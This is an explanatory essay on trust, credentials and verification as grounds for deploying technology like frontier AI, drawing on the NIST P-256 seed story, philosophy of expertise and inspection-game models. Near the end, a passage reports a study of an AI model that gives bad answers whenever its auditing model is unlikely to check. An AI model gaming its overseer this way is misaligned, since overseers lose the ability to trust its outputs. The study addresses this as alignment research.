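# Trust and verification as grounds for deploying powerful technology

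## What it means for a deployment to rest on trust, credentials or verification

Most people cannot judge the safety of the technologies they depend on. Airline passengers don't inspect the turbines, and patients don't rerun the drug trials. They accept a technology because they trust the people who built it, because an institution has given it credentials, or because someone independent has verified it. Philosophers, economists, arms inspectors, accountants and computer scientists have all studied how reliable these grounds are. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has made the subject pressing again, since a handful of companies build it and very few outsiders can examine it. The practical questions are when each ground justifies a deployment, meaning the release of a technology for use among people it could harm, and what checking cannot establish, however thorough it is.

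An episode from cryptography has all three grounds in a single product.

### The seeds behind the NIST curves

When a browser connects to a bank, it has to make sure that the machine at the other end really belongs to the bank. Much of the web does this with elliptic-curve cryptography, which depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a set of standard curves in 2000. They have the form

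*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*)

where *p* is a fixed prime number and "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. Whoever designs the curve chooses *b*. As the mathematician John D. Cook explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026), nearly every value of *b* should give a secure curve, as far as anyone knows, but in principle someone with inside knowledge could engineer a value that weakens the encryption.

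To guard against this, the designers took an arbitrary 20-byte number, the seed, put it through a hash function (a scrambling procedure whose output nobody can steer) and derived *b* from the result. NIST published the seeds with the curves, so anyone could repeat the hash and check that *b* came from the seed. The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, which did not explain them, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

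Hashing prevents a designer from starting with a weak curve and working back to a seed, but the designer can still try one seed after another until a weak curve turns up, then publish that seed. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), a study of how much work this kind of sabotage would take, describes a central authority that produces a curve *E*, a point *P* on it and supporting data *S*, such that *A*(*E*, *P*, *S*) = 1, where *A* is whatever test the public applies before it accepts a curve. The NIST seeds are an example of *S*. The public could check that the curve matched its seed, but a curve from a saboteur who had tried many seeds would also pass that test.

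People had reason to wonder about the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves, because the NSA had planted a backdoor, a hidden way in, in another piece of standard cryptography, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the agency, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein wrote to Jerry Solinas of the NSA to ask where the seeds had come from. Solinas replied that they were hashes of a humorous English sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but that he had forgotten the exact words. Steve Weis (2019) filed a public records request, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, asking NIST for any documents on the choice of seeds. Solinas died in early 2023. That October, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Filippo Valsorda offered a prize to whoever could recover the sentences.

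The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, not from sentences. In October 2026 a team at the AI company Anthropic, including Weis, traced them with the company's model, Claude, and claimed the bounty. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how the seeds were generated. A program started drand48, a generator that comes with Unix-like systems, from the current time in seconds. It drew 20 bytes at a time, tried each batch as a seed and threw out those that gave no valid curve. For the curve P-256, the starting time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program to verify the claim.

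The finding limits how many seeds the NSA could have chosen from. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. If the agency could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, it had 2³⁰ possible seeds, about a billion. Bernstein and his colleague Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weakness that drew on 2⁷⁰ possibilities, a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the finding rules out their technique, and that 2³⁰ options are too few to embed any backdoor that only the NSA could use. The calculation allows for 16 candidates because the original program passed over about half of the usable seeds (the 876th candidate would have served for P-256), and nobody has found out why.

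### The terms

Trust means relying on someone because you believe they are competent and will act well, without checking each act. A trusts B to do X, but people often leave out the X and then misunderstand one another. A bank in 2010 might sensibly have trusted the NSA to choose elliptic curves that would keep out foreign spies, but not to refrain from leaving a way in for itself.

The belief that B will do X also has two components, competence and intentions, and evidence that strengthens one can weaken the other. Those who suspected the seeds feared a highly competent agency, because planting a flaw that outsiders would miss for 25 years would have required its mathematicians to know a great deal that nobody in the universities knew. Solinas is the reverse case, since he appears to have answered Bernstein honestly but was wrong. People who trusted his good faith judged him correctly, but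 the sentence that some of them tried to guess by relying on his memory did not exist.

B is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, whether or not anyone believes it is. Engineers who adopted Dual_EC_DRBG in good faith trusted a source that did not deserve it, while those who doubted the seeds were mistaken. A survey can measure trust, but measuring trustworthiness requires evidence about B's conduct, and a campaign that raises trust without improving trustworthiness makes nobody safer. Reliance requires no belief about B at all. Someone whose bank offers only P-256 relies on the curve, even if they deeply distrust the NSA.

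A credential is an institution's statement that a person, firm or product meets its standard. Licences, certificates and accreditations are the usual forms, and NIST's adoption of the curves also served as a credential. A credential saves each user from investigating, but it is only as reliable as the investigation behind it. NIST's adoption added little assurance about the origin of the seeds, because NIST got them from the NSA.

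Verification means establishing whether a claim is true from evidence that the claimant does not control. Valsorda's rerun is a very clear example. The seeds had been in public documents since 2000, where neither the NSA nor Anthropic could alter them, the generator is standard software, and the claim was exact enough that a single wrong byte would have disproved it. Nobody had to trust Anthropic or Claude. Most people will never run the program, though, and will take Valsorda's word for the result. People have long disputed whether verification replaces trust or only moves it to the checker.

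### One product, several grounds

On 2 December 2026, less than seven weeks after the seeds were explained, the NSA urged owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. According to a joint statement by US agencies, reported in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA did not name the systems.

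Outsiders had only the advisory's wording to go on. In October Valsorda had said that he would now personally recommend the NIST curves over their best-known rival, which Bernstein designed. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the list of algorithms the agency wanted operators to look for that 256-bit curves of both families, including P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Ryan Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, inferred less from the same list. The agency's earlier guidance already specified a larger curve, P-384, and long keys for RSA, an older method, so Hurst would have expected those choices with or without a new attack. Hurst thinks the public text cannot show which reading is right.

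Google then announced that from 15 March its Chrome browser would show a full-page warning in front of sites whose certificates depend on P-256 signatures. It did not explain why it had singled out that curve, though Martin (2026) notes in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that it may simply have been following the NSA's guidance. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, is also moving away from P-256 and said that it had no inside information, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). By contrast, Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare wrote that his company had received a briefing, that the matter was a big deal, and that it could not yet give all the details. Tsai (2026) reproduces his post in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

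A person who opens a bank's website over a connection secured with P-256 depends on a chain of claims. The grounds for accepting them vary from claim to claim and have changed within a few months.

| What has to be true | Ground before October 2026 | Ground in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The curve follows from its published seed | Verification: anyone can repeat the hash | Unchanged |
| Nobody went looking for a seed that gives a weak curve | Trust in the NSA | Verification of how the seeds arose, with the skipped candidates unexplained |
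| The curve is fit for general use | Credential: NIST's standard | The same credential, which browser makers have stopped treating as enough |
| The key on the screen belongs to the bank | Credential: the signature of a certificate authority, a body that vouches for websites | Unchanged |
| Nobody has a fast way to break the curve | 25 years of open attempts, all of which failed | Trust in the agencies and companies that have seen the new discoveries |

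The bottom row moved in the opposite direction from the seeds. Until December, anyone could read the published attacks and see how far they fell short. Now a small group knows more than has been published, and everyone else relies on its word for both alarm and reassurance. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could explain are staying quiet. The obvious case for their silence is that anyone can use a published attack as well as check it. The same conflict between openness and safety arises with other dangerous technologies, including AI.

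### What a deployer has to show

The seeds and the warning concern different claims about the same curve. If P-256 does turn out to be weak, the seeds will still have come from a clock. Valsorda's check supported a claim about how the NSA had behaved in 1997, and it could not have revealed an attack that nobody had yet found. Confusing one claim with another is easy, and a deployer may gain by it, so it helps to keep apart four things that a company or government may need to establish before it releases a powerful technology:

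- that the product is safe, in that it does no unacceptable harm in ordinary use;
- that it is secure, in that it holds up against people who try to break it, steal it or turn it to their own ends;
- that the deployer will behave as promised, for instance in what it does with users' data or when it discovers a fault;
- that the deployer has the right to make this decision for the people it affects.

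Safety, security and promises about conduct each call for different evidence. Trials and a record of normal use help show whether a technology is safe. They are much weaker evidence of security, because an attacker looks for conditions that normal use never produces. A car with excellent brakes can still have a lock that a thief can open with a laptop. No test of the product at release can confirm a promise about the deployer's future conduct. People can instead examine the deployer's past behaviour, what it stands to gain by breaking its word, and whether anyone will be in a position to notice.

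The right to decide is a matter of legitimacy, a word with two senses. A deployment is legitimate in the descriptive sense if the people affected accept it. It is legitimate in the normative sense if the deployer has a right to go ahead that those people have reason to accept. P-256 did well on the descriptive measure, at least among engineers. AsiaOne cites figures showing that a little more than half of the hundreds of millions of certificates issued in November 2026 contained a P-256 key. Most of the people whose messages those keys protect have never heard of the curve, and have accepted it only in the sense that they haven't objected. It is a normative question whether an agency whose work includes breaking codes should have been choosing constants for everyone else's codes, and the timestamps have no bearing on it. Answering it would require asking who gave the agency that role, whom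 it consulted, and whether anyone outside could have refused.

### Why frontier AI raises the question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train these systems by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well on a wide range of tasks. Engineers do not write the rules the system ends up following, and reading the numbers does not reveal how it will act in a new situation. The companies generally keep private the numbers, the training data and many of the test results for their strongest systems.

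Users see a system's answers one at a time, so they are unlikely to find rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. A user who has held 200 conversations with it has about a 1 in 500 chance of having seen the fault. If the public holds ten million conversations a day, the fault occurs about a hundred times daily. An inspection's detection probability is the chance that it finds a fault that is present. For one person trying out a chatbot, that probability can be close to zero.

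Bystanders are worse placed, since they have nothing to try out. December's cryptographic discoveries are an example. They came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Financial Times report cited by AsiaOne. Someone who has never used either company's products may still have savings protected by a P-256 certificate, yet they had no say in the research and cannot find out the results. They have to depend on intermediaries. For AI, the two most important kinds are auditors and evaluators. Auditors are outside parties that check an organisation's claims and practices against a standard, while evaluators test the AI system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test it promised without learning whether the model is dangerous. Evaluators could find a model harmless when they test it, but that would not tell them what the company plans to do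 with the next one.

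## Philosophical and historical arguments about trust and checking

People who leave checking to an auditor or evaluator are still relying on somebody. Philosophers have tried to work out what this reliance is and when it makes sense. Historians and sociologists have asked why people in some periods accepted a gentleman's word, while in others they wanted a licence or numerical evidence.

### Good will, interests and trustworthiness

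In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance. For her, trusting someone means counting on their good will, and so accepting that they could harm you. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because he didn't keep his hours for their sake. Baier also imagines a food shop after somebody has poisoned goods on its shelves. People with nowhere else to go still rely on the shop, but they no longer trust it. They count on security guards to frighten off the poisoner and on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote that the trusting can be betrayed "or at least let down", though later philosophers often credit her with the view that broken trust is always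 betrayal.

In Baier's analysis, A trusts B with C, where C is something A cares about and B has some discretion in looking after it. B needs this discretion because A can't foresee everything, but it also lets B hide carelessness. A careless surgeon can pass off the result as an honest judgement that turned out badly, and keep the patient's trust. B can also fail by doing too much. Baier's example is a well-meaning babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it without being asked.

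Baier says that people can trust firms and nations as well as individuals. Trust in firms and nations is a less clear case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats trust between persons as the dominant model. Any good will a company has belongs to people who may resign or be outvoted.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, the political scientist Russell Hardin (2002) gives an account of trust that doesn't depend on good will. On this account, which he calls encapsulated interest, I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, and this gives you a reason of your own to take my interests into account. The account applies easily to companies. A bank looks after its customers' money partly because they could take it elsewhere. The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected that trust of this kind reduces to knowledge and power, and Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*,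 replies that Becker oversimplifies. Whether or not it counts as trust, encapsulated interest requires a relationship that the trusted party wants to keep. People who live downwind of a chemical plant may buy nothing from it, so they have no business to withdraw. A firm that is close to bankruptcy, or that expects one success to be worth more than all its later business, has less to lose even by cheating its customers. On Hardin's account, then, outsiders should ask who can walk away from a deployer and how much it would lose if they did.

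A relationship can be stable in Hardin's sense and still be a bad one. Baier proposes testing whether it would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. If a company learns that its customers count on its engineers' professional pride, the engineers will probably take more pride in their work. If the customers learn that the company counts on their never reading the contract, some of them will read it and leave. Baier warns, though, that trust is "a fragile plant", and that inspecting its roots can kill it even if they were healthy. She suggests that it may be wiser to apply the test only where some distrust already exists, but admits that this is a very risky bet on the justice of the system one lives in. The bet is riskier with a powerful technology, because the first reason for distrust may be a disaster.

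Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, drawn from her BBC Reith Lectures, argues that people worry too much about trust and too little about trustworthiness. British polls seemed to show that the public had lost faith in hospital consultants, yet patients still wanted operations and were annoyed by delays. O'Neill thinks behaviour is better evidence of trust than poll answers when people have a choice, as they do between tap and bottled water, but is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust when they have none. Increasing trust is a strange aim in any case, because people also trust confidence tricksters. O'Neill wants people to be able to trust only those who deserve it, which requires evidence that people can check.

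### Choosing between experts

Such evidence is hardest to get when the other person knows far more than you do. For example, the owner of a small online shop whose site uses a P-256 certificate may have read about the NSA's December warning but be unable to tell whether the curve is weak. According to the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), she can still rationally believe that it is weak if she has good reasons to believe that someone who has seen the new discoveries has good reasons to believe it. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who says that his company received a briefing, could be a link between them. The chain may have any number of links, but someone at the far end must have evidence about the curve.

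Hardwig accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. The owner could ask other specialists whether Prince is reliable, but that would only extend and refine her reliance on experts. If she tried to settle the mathematics herself, she would end up with a worse belief. Experts also have to rely on others within their own fields. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. The teams then measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how a given number in the paper had been produced.

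Hardwig says a layperson may still refuse to defer on the grounds that an expert is biased, is lying or is covering for colleagues. But he offers little help when experts disagree, saying only that the layperson must suspend belief or choose on some basis that isn't rational. The shop owner faces this kind of disagreement. Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's list of algorithms as a sign that P-256 is probably broken, but Ryan Hurst thinks the list can't show this.

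Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

The shop owner could start with the arguments. Some of what experts say is esoteric, meaning a novice can't judge it, but anyone can judge the rest. Hurst's argument rests partly on the agency's earlier guidance, which the shop owner can look up, but only specialists can judge whether the new list reveals a mathematical discovery. Goldman adds that if one expert keeps answering the other's points and the other doesn't answer theirs, this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, although a polished debater can create the same impression.

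Next she might count heads. Google and Mozilla are both moving away from P-256, which looks like two votes for Valsorda. Goldman shows with a short calculation why it may not be. Let *H* be the claim that the curve is weak, *X* the event that one expert believes *H*, and *Y* the event that a second expert believes it too. The combined weight of their agreement is

P(*X* and *Y* | *H*) / P(*X* and *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

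where P(*X* | *H*) is the probability of *X* if *H* is true. Suppose the first expert is four times as likely to believe *H* when it is true as when it is false. Someone who began at even odds should then move to 80 percent. A second expert who is equally good, and who reached the conclusion separately, contributes another factor of four and brings the figure to 94 percent. But if the second expert would have followed the first whether *H* was true or false, the last bracket equals one and the figure stays at 80. Google may simply be following the NSA's guidance, in which case its decision tells the shop owner almost nothing new about the curve.

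David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof needs an illegitimate assumption. The objection has some merit, because a follower who picked her leader with care, and would have dropped a bad one, does add evidence. The shop owner would again have to find out whether Google or anyone else took that kind of care.

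Goldman regards credentials as a form of agreement by the people who award them, so they have the same weakness as head counts. Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The shop owner can ask who profits from selling upgrades, though it may be everyone. Alexander Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, suspects that usually either all the experts have interests that differ from the novice's or the novice can't tell which of them do.

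Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may later become one that anyone can check. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, if somebody publishes an attack on P-256, the shop owner will learn who read the list correctly, though too late for her present decision. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic than Goldman and doubts that novices can reliably reach a better-justified judgement in such cases.

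The shop owner doesn't have to decide which experts are right. Replacing a certificate usually costs little and a broken one could cost her a great deal, so she can simply switch. With a new technology, the cautious option is usually to wait before releasing it, so disagreement among experts is not a reason to go ahead.

### From gentlemen to numbers

For most of history, people had fewer kinds of evidence than Goldman lists and relied heavily on one or two. In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), Steven Shapin describes how natural philosophers in seventeenth-century England decided whose reports of experiments to believe. They trusted gentlemen, who had their own income, so in theory nobody could buy their testimony or order them to give it. Calling a gentleman a liar could also lead to a duel. The paid assistants who did much of the work in Robert Boyle's laboratory depended on a master,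 so their word counted for less. Social standing was a crude but not absurd guide to a witness's interests, and its main defect was that it led philosophers to discount many of the people who had watched the experiments.

An honour code needs a community small enough for people to know who has broken it. Hardin (2004) observes that members of a very small, close society punish free-riders, so self-interest and moral commitment favour the same behaviour. Large and mobile societies lose much of that pressure. In *Production of Trust*, the sociologist Lynne Zucker studied the American economy between 1840 and 1920 and distinguished three ways of producing trust. Process-based trust comes from past dealings with a person or firm, or from its reputation. Characteristic-based trust comes from shared background, such as family or ethnicity. Institution-based trust comes from formal arrangements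 that work between strangers, such as professional certification or an escrow account, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised. Immigration, internal migration and the rapid turnover of businesses disrupted the first two, and Americans turned to institutions.

Shapiro, in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, reports the sociologist Mark Granovetter's view that social relations, rather than contracts or authority structures, are mainly responsible for trust in economic life. This view can be reconciled with an emphasis on institutions, because people can rely on both. A licence helps a patient find a qualified surgeon, and a friend who works at the hospital may tell her which surgeon to avoid. But when a company releases a product to millions of people at once, hardly anyone knows an insider who can give similar advice.

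In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter argues that experts replace their own judgement with strict quantitative rules when they are weak and face suspicious outsiders, rather than because numbers are more accurate, which is the usual explanation. The elite state engineers of nineteenth-century France had enough standing to rely on their own discretion. The US Army Corps of Engineers, by contrast, had to defend its dams and canals against railways, power companies and rival agencies, so it developed cost-benefit analysis into a set of uniform rules. The numbers made favouritism harder to hide, but somebody still had to decide which benefits to count and what they were worth. A published safety score may therefore be a sign that outsiders distrust its publisher, though the score may still be right.

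In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on morals and reputation, from social trust, which rests on laws and security technologies that make strangers predictable. You can trust a friend to carry a parcel across town, but a worldwide delivery service depends on social trust. Schneier worries that people confuse the two when they think of companies as friends. He argues that companies profit from this mistake and that AI systems that converse in ordinary language will make it easier to make. He wants governments to regulate the companies behind these systems.

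Baier would classify much of what Schneier calls social trust as reliance, because it works even without good will between people. That is a strength, but the laws and inspectors behind it must also deserve confidence. Möllering (2005) notes that institutions themselves become objects of trust once people rely on them.

### The case against checking

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that much auditing has become a ritual. Auditors often can't inspect work such as teaching, nursing or lending directly, so they inspect the organisation's systems for controlling it. The organisation learns to produce the records the auditors require. The auditors' opinion then reassures outsiders, although nobody can say how much it reveals about the quality of the work. When a scandal shows that the audits missed something, people usually respond by demanding more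 audits.

O'Neill describes how the "audit explosion", Power's phrase, has affected British public services. Schools have reason to choose the exam board with the easier papers, and hospitals can shorten their waiting lists fastest by favouring certain procedures over more urgent ones. Professionals then draw criticism for responding to these incentives. Experiments have since measured how monitoring changes behaviour, with mixed results.

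C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) raises a problem that would remain even if the auditors measured the right things. Experts have reasons that outsiders can't follow. When experts must justify themselves to the public, they can deceive it by inventing a simpler reason and acting as before, or they can limit themselves to actions they can justify publicly, which makes their work worse. For example, an experienced mechanic may want to ground an aircraft because the engine sounds wrong to her, but let it fly because she knows she would have to defend the delay to a manager with a checklist. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, but he argues that it also does harm, which the people who demand it seldom consider.

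O'Neill's "intelligent accountability" partly answers both critics. She would have professionals explain their successes and failures to independent judges with enough time and experience to assess the explanation, and would rely much less on standard indicators. These judges could look at the work as well as the paperwork, which addresses Power's complaint, and the mechanic could explain the sound to another mechanic. But the public would then have to trust the judges. Goldman points out that a whole discipline can share a bias, and a panel of mechanics might share a dangerous habit. So intelligent accountability still needs some facts that anyone can see, such as how many aircraft crashed.

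O'Neill also argues that openness is the wrong target, because deception damages trust far more than secrecy does. An organisation can publish a great deal without giving readers anything to test. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI companies that name broad categories of training data but withhold the specifics. More disclosure of this kind wouldn't meet O'Neill's standard, which is that a reader should be able to trace a particular claim to a particular source and check it in some way.

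### Whether verification only moves trust

A sceptic about checking can go further than Power or Nguyen and argue that verification never reduces the need for trust. For example, a customer who suspects her butcher of selling short weight can ask him to put the meat on a scale, but then she relies on the scale and on the inspector who sealed it. If she has someone test the scale, she relies on the tester's weights. Hardwig's point about ranking experts applies at each step, and O'Neill agrees that elaborate safeguards must in the end rest on trust. The customer must eventually take something on trust, so the sceptic concludes that verification has only moved her trust from one place to another.

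The argument is right up to its last step, which fails because it assumes that trust is equally risky whoever or whatever is trusted. The butcher gains by giving short weight, while the scale's maker gains nothing from the sale and doesn't know it is taking place. The customer has to judge the butcher's character to trust him, but to trust the scale she only has to believe that it shows the right weight. Anyone can check that by weighing a bag of sugar, and a faulty model would cause complaints in hundreds of shops. Checkers can also check each other instead of answering to one final guardian. If butchers, inspectors and scale makers can each expose the others, a fraud would need all of them to keep quiet.

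Moving trust from one party to another is a gain when the new party has less to win by lying, when the claim that must still be trusted is narrower, and when other people can repeat the check. By Goldman's calculation, the checker must also be more likely to endorse the claim when it is true than when it is false. Valsorda's rerun of the seed program did well on all these counts, since any programmer could repeat it and embarrass him if he had misreported the result. NIST's adoption of the curves moved trust without any such gain, because the seeds still came from the NSA.

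Trusting the scale instead of the butcher can even leave the customer worse off. If the butcher owns the scale, adjusts it himself and pays the inspector who seals it, the customer is as easy to cheat as before but no longer watches for a thumb on the scale. Even an accurate scale may make the customer less careful. It measures only the meat's weight, but a customer who sees an official seal may not think to ask how old the meat is.

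### Safe and authorised

Even if checking went perfectly and everyone accepted a proof that a new technology was safe, that alone would not show that its maker was entitled to release it.

"Safe" means that the risk is acceptably low. A test can measure the risk, but if a trial shows that a product will kill one user in a million, somebody still has to decide whether that is tolerable, for what benefit, and whether people who get none of the benefit should bear any of the risk.

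Even if everyone agrees on the threshold, the decision may not belong to the person who meets it. Baier's babysitter could paint the nursery with the least toxic paint on the market and produce a laboratory certificate to prove it, but the parents would still have grounds to complain because the nursery is theirs. Technologies can also change things that a safety test doesn't cover, such as who has work or who holds power over whom, and people have a claim to a say in those matters even if nobody gets hurt.

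A society that required furniture makers to get the public's permission before selling a new kind of chair would be poor and unfree. Makers don't need that permission because the law already allows anybody to sell chairs that meet certain standards, and people who dislike the chair needn't sit on it. Under such a rule, proof of safety can complete a maker's right to sell, but the right comes from the rule and from whoever had the authority to make it. Where no such rule exists, or where people can't avoid the product, proof of safety doesn't establish a right to sell it. Authorisation doesn't show that a product is safe, either, since a legislature can lawfully permit something dangerous.

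Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) sets out standards for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules across borders without a world government to appoint them. To be legitimate in the normative sense, such a body must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and the people subject to the rules must have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. The institution should not persist in serious injustice, though it need not be perfectly just. It should provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and its conduct should broadly match its declared procedures and goals. It also needs the continuing consent of democratic states, and it must give outsiders enough information to contest the terms on which it is accountable.

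A company that releases a product isn't a rule-making body, so the criteria apply only by analogy. The analogy is closest where people can't opt out, because the company's choices then bind them much as a rule would. Checking can help with several criteria. An auditor can compare a company's conduct with its promises, and trials can provide evidence about the benefits. The demand for information faces Nguyen's problem, since the outsiders who most need to contest a decision may be the least able to follow the experts' reasons. Consent is a different kind of requirement, because a state has to give it and no measurement can replace it. A licence from one democracy gives a company that country's consent, but not the consent of people elsewhere who will live with the same product.

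## Game-theory models of when checking deters and what a passed test proves

Checks can change the behaviour of people who expect them. A butcher who knows that an inspector may visit with her own weights has a reason to keep his scale accurate even on days when she doesn't come. How often she has to visit to keep him honest is a problem in game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side must anticipate the other. The US arms control agency commissioned studies of such problems in the early 1960s, and Dresher (1962) analysed an early version for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. Other models examine how much a clean result should reassure people and why some parties refuse inspection altogether.

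### The deterrence inequality

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to break a rule. It gains *b* if nobody notices and loses *F* if somebody does. An inspector visits with probability *p* and, if there is a violation, finds it with probability *d*. She therefore catches a violator with probability *pd*, and the firm's average payoff from violating is

(1 − *pd*)*b* − *pdF*

Complying pays zero, so violation is not worthwhile when

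*pd* ≥ *b* / (*b* + *F*)

This is the simplest member of a large family of models. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys their use in arms control, accounting and pollution. If *b* is 10 and *F* is 40, the inspector has to catch at least 20 percent of violations. If her tests find half of violations, she has to inspect 40 percent of the time. If *b* is 100 and *F* is 5, the threshold is 95 percent. With tests that find 60 percent of violations, she can't reach it even by inspecting every time, so she needs a better test or a heavier penalty. If she inspected every time with the same test, *F* would have to rise to about 67.

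The formula assumes that a violator loses the gain if caught. Some violators keep it, for example because their product has already taken over the market. Deterrence then requires *pd* ≥ *b*/*F*, a threshold that is 25 percent in the first example and can't be met in the second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar condition for firms that save money by neglecting data protection.

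*F* is often smaller in practice than on paper. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Washington is reluctant to act on other countries' treaty violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. NIPP is a critic of that process, but the problem is general. In the first example, a regulator that punishes only one in four of the violations it finds has to find 80 percent of all violations instead of 20 percent.

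The value of *d* can be misleading too, because a violator will look for the weakest check. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the detection probability of a whole inspection system is roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would notice 90 percent of forbidden work at declared data centres but only 10 percent at secret ones, a violator will build a secret one unless it costs too much.

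Repeated audits are more likely to find a fault than a single audit, but how much more likely depends on why the auditor misses faults. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor examines 8 of a firm's 20 controls each year and spots a faulty one 80 percent of the time. She has a 32 percent chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69 percent chance over three. The 69 percent figure assumes that she misses faults by chance. If she instead misses a fifth of faults because her method can't detect them, the chance over three audits is 63 percent, and more audits can never raise it above 80 percent.

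Deterrence also depends on the timing of inspections and whether the violator can observe them. In Dresher's game, as von Stengel (2014) describes it, the inspector has to spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. In the smallest case, she has one perfect inspection for two days, Monday and Tuesday. If *b* and *F* both equal 1, the threshold for deterrence is a 50 percent chance of inspection, which she just reaches by tossing a coin to choose the day, provided the violator can't see what she does. If he can see that she has used her inspection on Monday, he can cheat safely on Tuesday. Her best plan is then to inspect on Monday with probability one third and otherwise on Tuesday, but he still makes an average profit of a third of a unit, even though he would count as deterred under the simple inequality.

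### Why some violation persists

If each inspection costs the inspector money and every firm complies, inspecting is a waste, so she stops. Firms then gain by violating, and when enough of them do, inspecting becomes worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, both sides mix their choices.

Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1, a violation she misses costs her 50 and a violation she catches costs her nothing. Her tests find half of all violations, so inspecting a firm is worthwhile only if at least 4 percent of firms are violating. In equilibrium, exactly 4 percent of firms violate, and she inspects 40 percent of the time, the rate at which violators in the first example break even.

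If the government doubles the penalty from 40 to 80, the violation rate remains 4 percent. The inspector inspects less, because inspecting 22 percent of the time is now enough to keep violators at break-even. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for a pair of AI models, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to audit the answers. Heavier penalties for bad answers reduce auditing, while the frequency of bad answers depends on the auditor's own payoffs. The paper's remedy is to keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. In tests with a small language model, this reduced hallucinations, or made-up answers, on programming tasks by as much as 52 percent.

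In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport recovered only about half their cost in fines. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models the passengers and inspectors as players in a game. In equilibrium, the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. A higher fine does reduce fare dodging in this model, because the transport authority collects the money and so has more reason to check. In equilibrium, the fines also exactly cover the inspectors' cost. Munich's inspection rate was close to the predicted one, but the fines fell short, partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them.

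### Committing to inspect

An inspector can do much better if she can commit in advance to how often she will inspect. Maschler's *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (1966) lets her announce this, but the other player can't threaten to cheat because he has already promised to comply.

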